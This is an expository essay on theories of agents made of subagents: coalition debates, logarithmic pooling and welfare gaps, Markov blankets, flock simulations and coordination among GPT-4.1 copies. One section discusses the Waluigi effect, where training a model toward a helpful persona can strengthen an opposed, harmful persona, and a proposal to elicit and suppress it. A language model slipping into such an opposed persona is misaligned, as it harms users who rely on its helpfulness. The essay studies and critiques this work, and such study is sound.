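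Cole Wyeth, who works on mathematical models of ideal agents, doubted that a coalition of equals could last, since its members might choose a leader at random and obey. In his view, natural selection turns the parts of a tight coalition into gears in a larger machine. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms, some of which sting while others digest or reproduce. Wyeth said we understand the animal best as a single agent, because its parts cooperate so well that we can ignore them. He also noted that simple chess programs plan well without any subagents.

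Ngo replied that a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier. Whether that is true depends on what the members want. In the voting example, a random leader gives Alice and Bob 0.5 each, while a compromise gives them 0.8. But with the ten cakes, a random leader gives each five on average, and no other arrangement does better for both. Ngo admitted that coalitions can collapse, as countries often fall into dictatorship, but he thinks countries that avoid this tend to overtake those that don't. Another commenter objected that democracies have been dominant only since the eighteenth century and might lose their advantage once machines can do most human work. A few centuries of history are weak evidence for either view.

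Ngo replied that a chess program as strong as Stockfish plans well enough to account for every consideration, so it no longer needs to guard against flaws in its plans. He expects coalitions and ideal utility maximisers to behave alike only when an agent can plan in the real world as precisely as such a program plans in chess. A less capable agent benefits from a part that can reject a clever plan from experience, even if that part can't follow the plan's reasoning. He allows very simple utility maximisers at the bottom of his hierarchy, such as a subagent that spends one second trying to pick up a cup and gets 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking it over. Wyeth later said that he had lost some confidence in the standard theory, but that Ngo's alternative still didn't convince him.

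The last doubts were about whether the theory needs coalitions at all. One commenter argued that an individual agent could get the benefits of a coalition without building one, by choosing to listen to others and act as their coalition would want. Ngo compared this to saying that economics doesn't need companies because people could make separate contracts with each other. In principle they could, but one personnel policy governs all the dealings within a company, and an economist who looked only at separate contracts would struggle to explain why employees fight over the policy's terms.

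## Agents modelled as probability distributions

Ngo's coalition gets its beliefs and goals only through markets, auctions and votes, none of which is itself an agent. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which Ngo published with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor, models each member, and the group as a whole, as a probability distribution over outcomes. This theory doesn't use markets, auctions or votes.

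Suppose Alice spends each evening either out or at home, and her distribution gives going out a probability of 0.6. As in active inference, this number is a prediction and a goal at once. Her behaviour is a random draw from the distribution, so if she decides alone she goes out on six evenings in ten. Her utility for an outcome $o$ is the logarithm of the probability she gives it:

$$u_i(o)=\log P_i(o)$$

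An agent's utility for an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability she assigns to it, so utility is measured in nats. If she assigns probability 0.6 to going out and 0.4 to staying in, her utilities are log 0.6 = −0.51 and log 0.4 = −0.92. All utilities are negative, and the outcome she finds most probable is also the one she likes best. The theory assumes a finite number of outcomes, each with a nonzero probability.

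Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm with language models in mind. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the log-probability of the tokens that actually follow. The logarithm also makes it easy to convert between utilities and probabilities. Alice's distribution can be recovered from her utilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

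### Two ways of pooling

Suppose Bob gives going out a probability of 0.8, and he and Alice have to spend the evening together. A pooling rule turns their two distributions into one. With weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1, the two standard rules are

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o)=\sum_i \beta_i P_i(o) \qquad\qquad P_{\log}(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where $Z$ rescales the products so that they add up to 1. With equal weights, the linear pool is the ordinary average, 0.7. The logarithmic pool uses geometric averages instead. These are √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.693 for going out and √(0.4 × 0.2) = 0.283 for staying in, and rescaling gives going out a probability of 0.710.

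Linear pooling is equivalent to picking one member at random and letting that member decide, like the random dictator in the pollution study. Logarithmic pooling averages the members' utilities and converts the result back into probabilities, so it applies Harsanyi's weighted sum to log-probabilities. Harsanyi's group agent would always choose the outcome with the highest total, whereas the logarithmically pooled agent only chooses it most often.

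The rules treat strong objections differently. If Bob thinks an outcome is almost impossible and Alice thinks it is likely, the linear pool still gives it about half of Alice's probability. The logarithmic pool gives it very little, because multiplying by a number near zero leaves a number near zero, so any member can come close to vetoing an outcome.

### The welfare gap

To decide whether a member benefits from joining, Lee and colleagues compare the member's expected utility when the pool produces the outcomes with its expected utility when its own distribution does. The difference is the welfare gap:

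$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_i]-\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

Both terms use the member's utilities and differ only in the source of the outcomes. A group is unanimous if no member's gap is negative, and strictly unanimous if every gap is positive.

The gap can also be written as

$$\Delta_i=H(P_i)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how uncertain a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprise for someone who expects $P_i$ when outcomes follow $P$. A member gains if its entropy exceeds the pool's by more than the divergence between them.

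### Why two outcomes are not enough

With two outcomes, let $x_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives to going out and $x$ the pool's probability. The gap simplifies to

$$\Delta_i=(x-x_i)\,\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$$

The logarithm is positive for a member who prefers going out and negative for one who prefers staying in. So a member gains only if the pool favours that member's preferred option more strongly than the member does. The logarithmic pool always lies between its two members, so they cannot both gain.

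| Alice | Bob | Pool | Alice's gap | Bob's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.710 | +0.045 | −0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.567 | −0.226 | −0.323 |

In the first row both prefer to go out. Alice gains because the pool goes out more often than she would alone, and Bob loses because it goes out less often than he would. In the second row they want different things, and the pool is a compromise that leaves both worse off. One member's loss therefore need not be the other's gain, although Lee and colleagues describe the two-outcome case as a zero-sum tension. The impossibility also holds for larger groups, since the pool can never be as extreme as the most extreme member.

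This result depends on treating predictions and goals as the same thing. Suppose Alice goes out on nine evenings in ten although she would rather stay in, and Bob stays in on nine evenings in ten although he would rather go out. Pooling their distributions gives a 50–50 chance of going out, so each gets what they want half the time instead of a tenth of the time. An early theorem in the paper uses cases like this to show that everyone can gain from logarithmic pooling if utilities can differ from log-probabilities.

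### How everyone can gain with three outcomes

Now give Alice and Bob three options for the evening.

| | Concert | Boxing match | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.699 |
| Bob | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.699 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.0236 | 0.0236 | 0.9528 |
| Linear pool | 0.1505 | 0.1505 | 0.699 |

Alice's expected utility is −0.618 when she decides alone and −0.533 under the logarithmic pool, a gain of about 0.086 nats. By symmetry, Bob gains the same amount. Each gives very little probability to the other's alternative, so the pool puts most of the probability on dinner, the favourite of both.

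Under the linear pool, dinner is no more likely than before and half the probability Alice gave to concerts moves to boxing matches, so each of them loses about 0.853 nats. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. A mixture of different distributions is always more uncertain than its components are on average, so the weighted average of the gaps is negative and at least one member must lose. This counts somewhat against the random ballot Ngo proposed for his coalition, although his voters could bargain before they voted.

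The gain at three outcomes is sensitive to both the probabilities and the weights. If Alice and Bob each gave the other's alternative a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, and took the difference from the probability of dinner, each would lose about 0.055 nats by joining. Joining works better for them when each gives the other's alternative a lower probability. If Alice had nine-tenths of the weight in the original example, she would still gain, but Bob would lose about 1.02 nats, mostly because the pair would go to so many concerts.

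The general theorem is that for any number of members and any weights, as long as no member has all the weight, there are distributions over three or more outcomes for which every member gains. The proof uses the same construction as the example, in which all members share a favourite outcome, and each has an unlikely alternative of its own and an extreme aversion to the other members' alternatives.

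Members can all gain from pooling even if they have different favourites. Suppose Alice gives 0.41 to a concert, 0.40 to dinner and 0.19 to a gallery, while Bob gives 0.41 to boxing, 0.40 to dinner and 0.19 to a card game. If each gives one chance in a million to each of the other's two private options, the pool gives dinner, which is neither's first choice, a probability above 99%. Alice and Bob then each gain about 0.096 nats.

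Some agents can't form such a group, whatever their weights. Suppose three friends each assign probability 0.9 to a different city for their holiday and 0.05 to each of the other two. A friend gains only if the pool assigns more than 0.9 to that friend's city, which is possible for at most one city. A member who is indifferent between all outcomes can't gain from any pool.

### Whether a member's own parts gain

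Logarithmic pooling works in stages. If Alice is herself a pool of several parts, we can replace her with those parts and divide her weight among them in the same proportions, and the group's distribution does not change. A firm can therefore pool its departments or pool the staff of those departments directly, and get the same answer. Identical copies are a special case. If we replace Alice with ten clones that share her weight, the group behaves as before and each clone has her welfare gap. (If every clone had Alice's full weight, she could take over the group by copying herself.)

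Any agent can be split in this way. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three outcomes. We can choose almost any distribution for its first part, say (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and solve for the second, about (0.77, 0.18, 0.05), so that pooling the two with equal weights gives back the original. Lee and colleagues prove that this works for any number of parts, all different, even if we fix some of them in advance, as long as we add at least two more. So someone who models a person's hunger and ambition as subagents can always find further subagents that, pooled with those two, give the person's distribution.

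The gain does not carry over to the parts. For example, Alice, from the three-option example, can be split into two halves of equal weight. One half's odds of a concert relative to the other options are ten times Alice's, and the other half's are a tenth of Alice's.

| | Concert | Boxing match | Dinner | Gap on joining Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.300 | 0.0010 | 0.699 | +0.086 |
| Concert half | 0.811 | 0.0003 | 0.189 | −1.300 |
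| Dinner half | 0.041 | 0.0014 | 0.958 | −0.091 |

Alice gains from joining Bob, but both of her halves lose. The concert half loses because the group nearly always has dinner. The dinner half loses because the group occasionally goes to a boxing match, an outcome to which this half gives almost no probability. In the paper's own proof, the probability one part gives to some outcome approaches zero, while the rest of the parent makes up for it. The group still produces that outcome sometimes, so the part's loss grows without limit. So a group can stop being unanimous merely because we describe one of its members in more detail.

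The comparison is slightly unfair to Alice, though, because each half's gap measures the group against a world in which that half decides alone, when in fact the two halves already share their decisions. If we start instead from evenings that Alice decides, the concert half loses 0.55 nats when she joins Bob and the dinner half gains 0.72. The average of these changes equals Alice's gain of 0.086. For any split, the weighted average of the parts' changes equals the agent's change, because an agent's utility is the weighted average of its parts' utilities plus a constant. Measured this way, an agent that gains always has at least one part that gains, but it may still have parts that lose.

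### Near copies never all gain

Someone might hope to produce a strictly unanimous group cheaply by copying one agent several times and changing each copy a little. This does not work if the copies have to pool back to the original. Write each copy as

$$P_i(o)\propto P(o)\,e^{\varepsilon h_i(o)}$$

where $h_i$ says which outcomes copy $i$ favours more than the original does, and $\varepsilon$ is small. The leanings must cancel out, so $\sum_i\beta_i h_i=0$. To a first approximation, each copy's gap is

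$$\Delta_i\approx-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}_P(h_i,\log P)$$

A copy that shifts probability towards outcomes that are unlikely under the whole's distribution gains from pooling, because pooling moves probability back towards the likely outcomes, while a copy that shifts it the other way loses. These shifts cancel out across the copies, so the gains and losses do too, and the copies can't all gain. The only case the theorem doesn't cover is the one where every covariance is zero.

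Exact copies have gaps of zero, so members who share all their beliefs, counting goals as beliefs, gain nothing by forming a whole. Members who share nearly all their beliefs can't all gain either, except perhaps in that special case. Alice and Bob both gain because they agree about dinner and disagree about concerts by a factor of 300. This theory therefore doesn't show how shared beliefs could bind parts into a higher agent, at least when every part has to benefit.

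A strictly unanimous group, however, remains so under small changes. If Alice and Bob raised the probabilities they give each other's alternatives from 0.001 to 0.002, again taking the difference from dinner, each would still gain about 0.045 nats. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution close enough to a strictly unanimous pool is also the pool of some strictly unanimous group.

### Luigi and Waluigi

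The paper applies its theory to the Waluigi effect in language models, named after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. People who work with these models have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to provoke the opposite behaviour. In the theory, Luigi is a helpful persona, a subagent inside the model, and Waluigi is a persona with opposed preferences. Both are fixed distributions, and training can only change how much weight each one has.

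Persona $i$ has a profile, which records how much it favours each outcome compared with its average:

$$v_i(o)=\log P_i(o)-\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i]$$

If the weights change by small amounts $\Delta\beta_i$, the model's log-probabilities change by about $\sum_i\Delta\beta_i\,v_i(o)$. Two personas are opposed if the product of their profiles, averaged over the model's distribution, is negative. Now suppose that training raises Luigi's weight by $\delta$ but may change the model's overall log-probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$. If Waluigi is the only opposed persona, and nothing on Luigi's side loses weight, then Waluigi's weight must rise by at least

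$$\Delta\beta_W\ge\frac{\delta\,\|v_L\|^2-\varepsilon\,\|v_L\|}{|\langle v_W,v_L\rangle|}$$

where $v_L$ and $v_W$ are the two profiles, $\|v_L\|$ is the size of Luigi's, and I leave out a remainder that is negligible for small changes.

If both profiles have size 1 and are exact opposites, with $\delta$ = 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.02, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.08.

Lee and colleagues' statement of this special case has a flaw. They count neutral personas as being on Luigi's side, so no persona except Waluigi may lose weight. But the weights must add up to 1, so if Luigi and Waluigi both gain weight, another persona must lose some. The bound makes sense only if a neutral persona may lose weight. In the example, a persona that is indifferent to everything could lose 0.18.

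Even with that repair, the result follows almost directly from its assumptions. If one persona's influence grows and the model's behaviour hardly changes, something else must offset it. This could be a stronger Waluigi or, as the general form of the theorem allows, a weaker version of some other helpful persona. The important assumption is that behaviour hardly changes. Lee and colleagues justify it partly by the wish to keep the group of personas unanimous, but nothing in ordinary training preserves unanimity. Their better reason is that developers often penalise a model for departing from its earlier version, to preserve its abilities. Such a penalty limits the change, but developers who train a model to be helpful usually want its behaviour to change more than trivially.

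Lee and colleagues use a second theorem to argue for bringing Waluigi out on purpose and then suppressing it, which they call "shattering". Suppose a model does something harmful with probability 0.1. How far a small change can reduce that probability depends on how well the available personas' profiles line up with the harmful outcomes. If training creates a Waluigi whose profile adds a new direction related to the harm, developers can reduce the probability further with the same limit on change. With a limit of 0.1, the best reduction is about 1.8 percentage points if the old profiles capture 60% of the relevant direction, and about 3 points if the new profile supplies the rest.

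The advantage comes from having an extra direction in which to adjust the model, and any new persona whose profile was related to the harm would provide one, even a helpful persona. The comparison also counts only the change made while suppressing Waluigi, not the change needed to create it. The paper reports no experiment on either theorem, and it states that its personas need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real model.

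In *When Do Transformer Components Compose*, Ren, Lee and Kondor later measured the welfare gap in three language models. They divided each model's components into groups and counted a division as feasible if no group had a negative gap. Random divisions were often feasible in Llama 3.1 8B, rarely in Pythia 1.4B and never in Gemma 2 2B, although a search algorithm found feasible divisions in nearly every case. When the researchers scrambled the models' parameters, almost no divisions were feasible. The gap therefore seems to reflect something that models acquire in training, but Ren and colleagues leave open whether it is related to subagents.

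### Is a positive gap a reason to join?

Alice's gain of 0.086 nats comes from having dinner more often. If she likes dinner best, she could have it every night. Her expected utility would then be log 0.699 = −0.358, which is 0.260 better than her usual behaviour and about three times the gain from joining Bob. No distribution can give an agent in the theory more expected utility than getting its favourite outcome for certain, so an agent that could choose its behaviour freely would never need a group. Joining helps only agents that keep drawing at random from their distributions, which an expected utility maximiser would not do.

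One could answer that these agents are not maximisers, and that a language model does draw its next token at random. However, the way language models are trained doesn't quite support the choice of utility. Training changes the model's probabilities to fit a fixed text, whereas the welfare gap keeps a member's probabilities fixed and changes the outcomes. Learning to give likely text a high probability does not by itself make a model prefer a world that contains more of such text.

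The gap is also a strange measure if we read the distributions as ordinary beliefs. Suppose the 0.6 and the 0.8 are Alice's and Bob's forecasts of rain. Pooling them gives 0.710, and Alice's gap is positive, but pooling the forecasts does not make rain more likely.

The test is too strict in other ways. It compares the group's decision with what would happen if the member decided everything alone, but people who decline to join a group rarely get to do that. If Alice assigns going out a probability of 0.3 and Bob assigns it 0.8, both have negative gaps. But Alice is 0.197 nats better off under the pool than if Bob decided, and Bob is 0.370 nats better off than if Alice decided. If refusing to join meant a fight that either might win, both could have good reason to join. A positive gap is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a member to have reason to join. It shows only that the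 group's behaviour suits the member better than the member's own unaided behaviour would.

### What remains of the parts

The pooled distribution in the dinner example is (0.0236, 0.0236, 0.9528). Any agent can be split in infinitely many ways, so many pairs besides Alice and Bob would produce this distribution, including two clones that each had it. Someone who saw only how the group spent its evenings could not tell how many members it had, what they wanted or whether they had gained by joining. To identify the members, an observer would need further evidence, such as how the group's behaviour shifts when one member's weight changes.

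The whole does not represent its parts, but only because, like an ant colony without a self-model, it does not represent itself at all. It is a list of probabilities for concerts, boxing matches and dinners. For the same reason, it is doubtful whether everything the theory counts as an agent deserves the name. A loaded die has a distribution over six outcomes, so by this definition it is an agent that prefers sixes. A bare distribution would also fail a condition that, according to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, Ngo himself has suggested in conversation, which is that a part counts as a subagent only if it is aware of its situation and responds to it strategically.

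The theory clearly meets one of Jan Kulveit's three requirements for a formalism, that parts and wholes be the same type of object. We can pool a group's distribution with those of other groups, and repeat this at as many levels as we like. The weights are an exception, since they are neither agents nor produced by anything the agents do, and the theory does not explain where they come from.

The theory describes conflict between layers less well. It can express that Alice gains while a part of her loses, which most theories of aggregation can't, but it can't distinguish a cult from a family. The gap is zero both for a convert who has come to want exactly what the cult wants and for a daughter who happens to want exactly what her family wants. The two cases differ in how the convert came to want it and in what she can no longer do, but the theory doesn't represent influence on members or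 their abilities.

The theory represents beliefs and goals with the same numbers. That suits active inference, but describing a farmer who expects a drought and dreads it requires two numbers, one for how likely the drought is and one for how bad it would be.

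## Statistical boundaries and measured group effects

Karl Friston and others start from the division between an inside that could hold beliefs and an outside those beliefs are about. A loaded die has a probability distribution but lacks this division. They argue that anything that maintains a certain kind of statistical boundary behaves as if it were inferring what lies beyond the boundary and acting on the result. They apply this argument to groups as well as to cells and animals.

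### The Markov blanket

Suppose a sailor below deck learns about the weather only from a lookout. The lookout reports either storm or calm and is right 90% of the time, and the sailor hears the report correctly 90% of the time. In a storm, the sailor believes there is a storm with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and in calm weather with probability 0.18, so the belief and the weather are strongly linked. But once we know the lookout reported a storm, the sailor believes there is a storm with probability 0.9, whatever the weather.

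The report is a Markov blanket between the sailor and the weather. If $\mu$ stands for the inside, $\eta$ for the outside and $b$ for the blanket, the condition is

$$p(\mu,\eta\mid b)=p(\mu\mid b)\,p(\eta\mid b)$$

*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) also gives a version for normally distributed variables, in which the entries of the inverse covariance matrix that link inside and outside must be zero. For example, with one variable each for the inside, the outside and the blanket, if the blanket has a correlation of 0.8 with each side, the two sides must have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other.

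*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) uses a network of seven variables. Variable 5 has two causes (2 and 3) and two effects (6 and 7), and variable 4 is another cause of one of those effects. These five variables make up the blanket of variable 5, which leaves out only variable 1. Variable 4 belongs to the blanket because two causes of one effect become linked once we know the effect. For example, if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

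Friston's theory, the free energy principle, divides the blanket into sensory states and active states. Sensory states, like the lookout's reports, affect the inside, but the inside doesn't affect them. Active states, like the position of a rudder that the sailor controls, affect the outside, but the outside doesn't affect them.

### Blankets within blankets

Kirchhoff, Friston, Ensor Palacios and their co-authors propose that systems with blankets can assemble into a larger system with a blanket of its own. A cell's blanket is its membrane, and an organ's might be the surface cells that surround the cells deeper inside. They extend this nesting down to structures inside cells and out to parts of an organism's surroundings. They also allow us to regard anything with a blanket as at least a rudimentary agent that gathers evidence for its own existence.

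*As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) extends the series to human groups. A ministry might qualify as a single agent if some clerks open all the letters, some officials sign all the decisions, and everyone else deals only with colleagues. The clerks would then be the ministry's sensory states and the officials its active states. The proposal meets Jan Kulveit's requirement that a theory use the same type of object at every level, and the members don't have to agree about anything.

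### From a boundary to a belief

A blanket only determines which variables carry information about which others. The theory needs several further assumptions to describe the inside as having beliefs.

One assumption is that the system persists. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* starts by observing that living creatures keep returning to a limited range of states, and expresses this as a stable probability distribution over those states. This description fits an adult's body temperature better than the size of a firm that grows tenfold in a decade. Waade and colleagues note that a newer version of the theory, based on a system's paths through its possible states, doesn't need this assumption.

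Someone also has to specify what each internal state stands for. The theory assigns to each internal state $r$ a distribution $q(\varphi\mid r)$ over external causes $\varphi$, and adds a generative model $m$, which gives probabilities for those causes and for the sensations they produce. With sensory states $s$ and active states $a$, the free energy is

$$F=-\log p(s,a\mid m)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\varphi\mid r)\,\|\,p(\varphi\mid s,a)\big)$$

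The first term is surprise, which is high when the system's situation is improbable under the model. The second measures how far the system's belief is from the one that Bayes' rule would give.

For example, a bacterium's model might give a 90% chance that food is near, an 80% chance of detecting sugar if food is near, and a 20% chance of detecting it if not. The bacterium detects no sugar, but its internal chemistry still represents a 90% belief that food is near. Its free energy is 1.35 + 0.12 = 1.47. If the chemistry changes to represent the correct belief, 69%, the second term disappears and the total falls to 1.35. Changing the belief can't reduce it further, but if the bacterium swims to where it detects sugar and updates its belief again, the free energy falls to 0.30. In the theory, changing the belief is perception and swimming is action.

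The bacterium seems to want food because we chose a model of it in which food is expected, and we also chose what its chemistry stands for. In the theory, the expectations that serve as preferences describe the system's typical states, so a boulder at the bottom of a valley could count as preferring to be there.

Kirchhoff and colleagues recognise that their account also covers two coupled pendulums, which hardly anyone would call autonomous. They therefore distinguish "mere" active inference from the "adaptive" kind, in which a system can change how its senses and actions connect it to its environment. This excludes the pendulums, but the ability it requires doesn't follow from having a blanket. They also caution that an organism can *be* a model of its surroundings without having a representation of them. For example, a fish's body reflects how water flows.

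### Is the blanket in the world?

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued that this literature confuses two uses of the blanket. *The empire strikes back* (2021) summarises their view: "Pearl blankets" are features of a scientist's model, while "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its environment. If a model of the ship contains only the weather, the report and the sailor, the report is a perfect blanket in that model, even though the sailor on the real ship can also feel the waves.

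The theory also has a mathematical problem. Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai argued in 2021 that papers on the theory had used non-equivalent definitions of the blanket, and that the step from a blanket to inference needs assumptions the original argument left out. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) criticises the assumption that a blanket arises whenever inside and outside have no direct connection. That assumption comes from diagrams without loops and can fail in systems that change over time.

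In the sailor example, suppose the weather stays the same from one day to the next 90% of the time, and the sailor now hears every report correctly but a day late. If the lookout reports a storm today and the sailor also believes there is a storm, because of yesterday's report, the chance of a storm is 98%. If the sailor instead believes it is calm, the chance of a storm is 66%. The sailor's belief therefore carries information about the weather that today's report doesn't, although the lookout is still the sailor's only source.

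*The empire strikes back* replies that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same construct in two mathematical settings, one for static inference and one for systems that change at random over time. That may well be right mathematically, but the same definition can still describe a model that leaves out the waves. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts the warning against drawing conclusions about the world from a modelling tool, but argues that a blanket can be part of a good explanation when the explanation concerns boundaries. Each proposed blanket must then be judged by how well its model fits.

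Other critics, Raja and colleagues, argued that the theory can't apply to some interesting systems because they have no blanket. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, answers with a mathematical result that the probability of finding a blanket between a system's parts approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. The result uses "soft" blankets, which don't completely seal off the inside. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) adds that earlier methods assumed fixed blankets, which gave the false impression that flames and living creatures could not have one because their material is always changing. It proposes algorithms for finding blankets that move. A group whose members come and go would need this kind of blanket.

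These replies defend the theory's range but make blankets less useful for identifying agents. If nearly every large system has a blanket, we can't use blankets to tell an ant colony from a crowd. Two shoppers who have never met, and whose only contact with the rest of the economy is through prices, have a blanket around them as a pair, so a test based on blankets would count the pair as an agent, just as the causal test does.

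### A flock and a predator

*What the flock knows that the birds do not* describes an attempt to find such a blanket in a simulated group. The birds are active inference agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Each has eight neighbours and can head in any of four directions. Over several steps, birds across large areas of the grid come to fly the same way.

To find the flock's blanket, the researchers counted how often each pair of birds shared a heading. They applied a standard method for dividing a network into two communities, which gives every bird a score. The birds with scores closest to zero, usually 10 to 20% of the birds, form the blanket. The remaining birds on one side of zero are the inside of the flock, and those on the other side are its environment.

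This procedure doesn't test whether the inside is independent of the outside given the blanket. Because it always takes the birds with the lowest scores, it would label some birds as a blanket even if all 100 chose their headings at random. It also treats the inside and outside the same way, so the birds outside would be an equally good flock if we started from their side. The method shows that some birds fly together, but not that they form an agent.

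The researchers then added a predator, which appeared at a random place at step 5, before a large flock had formed, and again at step 35. Birds that sensed it entered a "stress" state and turned in random directions, and the stress spread to their neighbours. The researchers ran 500 simulations of 60 steps and excluded 32 in which the first disturbance hadn't died down before the second began. After the early attack, the birds' alignment kept rising for a short time before it fell. After the late attack, alignment fell sooner, although stress spread by the same rule both times.

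The paper suggests that information may travel more efficiently through a large flock. A simpler possible explanation is that the calm birds were still aligning at step 5, which hid the effect of the frightened ones, while at step 35 the flock had much more order to lose. Either way, the measure records how quickly the flock breaks up.

### Information that no member has

The study's more important test concerns what the flock knows. Recall Ann and Bob, who each look at a different one of two tossed coins. Whether the coins differ is the exclusive-or of the two results:

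| Ann's coin | Bob's coin | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | no |
| heads | tails | yes |
| tails | heads | yes |
| tails | tails | no |

Information theorists measure information in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Each coin carries 0 bits about whether the coins differ, and the pair carries 1. Partial information decomposition divides what two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ into four parts:

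$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=U_1+U_2+R+S$$

$U_1$ is the information that only the first source carries, and $U_2$ is the information that only the second carries. $R$ is redundancy, the information that either source provides alone, and $S$ is synergy, the information available only from both together. In the coin example, the whole bit is synergy. If Bob's coin were a copy of Ann's and the target were Ann's result, the whole bit would be redundancy.

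Synergy doesn't require the sources to cooperate, or even to interact. The coins could be in different cities, and nobody has to compare them.

For the flock, the sources were the states of two birds and the target was the quarter of the grid where the predator had appeared. The researchers analysed all 4,950 pairs in 1,000 simulations. As a baseline, they reassigned the predator's positions at random 500 times and recalculated the results. Unique information and redundancy never rose above this baseline. Synergy did, but on average only for the second predator, soon after it appeared. Synergy was significant in both attacks for adjacent birds, only in the second attack for birds three or five squares apart, and in neither attack for birds seven squares apart.

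These results are probably structured like the coins. A single bird's heading is little evidence of a disturbance, because a calm flock may be flying in any of the four directions. But if two birds in an organised flock head different ways, something has probably disturbed them. Before the flock has formed, mismatched headings are normal, so they are much weaker evidence of a disturbance.

An observer who compares birds can learn roughly where the predator was, and this is a real effect of the birds' coordination. Maisto and his co-authors call it implicit collective knowledge. However, the flock makes no obvious use of this information. The frightened birds turn at random, not away from the predator, so they would behave the same way without it. The analysis covers only pairs of birds, and it doesn't measure what the flock wants.

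### Ten language models guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups that did have a task. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

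Agents that all reason alike get stuck. If ten agents have a target of 87 and all choose 8, the total is 80, and if they all then choose 9, it is 90. The group can succeed only if its members choose different numbers, for instance if seven choose 9 and three choose 8.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the game's instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character with a job and a personality. In the third condition, the agents had personas and were also told to consider what the others might guess. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the conditions.

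One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next better than the members' separate guesses do:

$$S_{\text{macro}}=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess was from an equal share of the target. The baseline came from shuffling the order of the rounds in blocks. About 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, which is fewer than chance alone should produce. Riedl's evidence comes from combining the groups, which gave a highly significant test result and a typical bias-corrected score above zero in all three conditions.

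A second test measures how much synergy two agents' current guesses have about their next pair of guesses. About 32% of groups passed, or 20% with a more cautious way of measuring redundancy. The results depend heavily on the baseline, as these figures show:

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Finer data, steady trends removed (p-value) | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
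| Finer data, compared with agents that search without coordinating (p-value) | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error (p-value) | 0.974 | 0.846 | below 0.000001 |

The main analysis sorted guesses into two categories, high and low, while the "finer data" used three. Only the first two conditions show synergy when steady trends are removed, and only the third shows it against the stricter baseline. Riedl gives more weight to the stricter baseline because it removes patterns that agents would produce just by following the same feedback.

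The last row is the clearest sign of coordination. When agents thought about one another, their guesses became informative about where the group was heading. But in those groups, three agents' guesses predicted the next error no better than those of the best pair among them, and Riedl attributes the stability to agents aligning with the same overall signal. Much of the coordination in the best-coordinated groups therefore came from redundancy. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups did better when they had both.

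Results were mixed for four other models. Groups of agents running the small Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in at most 14% of games, while groups running any of the three larger models succeeded in 51 to 75%. For two of those three, personas alone worked better than personas with instructions to think about others. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles because a guess of 8 had been too low and 9 too high, and they didn't realise that the other agents' guesses had changed.

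Riedl warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated cognition and doesn't claim that the groups outperform a single agent. A single agent that controlled the total would have an advantage in this game, since it could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. The study gives reasonable evidence that a prompt can change how language models coordinate, though only in one game. It can't show that a group formed a goal of its own, because the prompt gave every agent the goal of matching the target.

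### Reconstructing what a group wants

To find a group's own goal, researchers would have to work out which beliefs and preferences best explain its behaviour as a whole. Waade and colleagues developed a method for this. They placed simulated agents inside a fixed blanket and gave the group a gambling task with three options that paid out at different rates. They then fitted a model to the group's choices, much as a psychologist would fit one to a person's. The fitted model was related to the members' own models, but not in a simple way. The researchers had built the blanket themselves, but in general the method works only if observers can identify what the group senses and does, choose a suitable type of model, and tell rival models apart by the group's behaviour.

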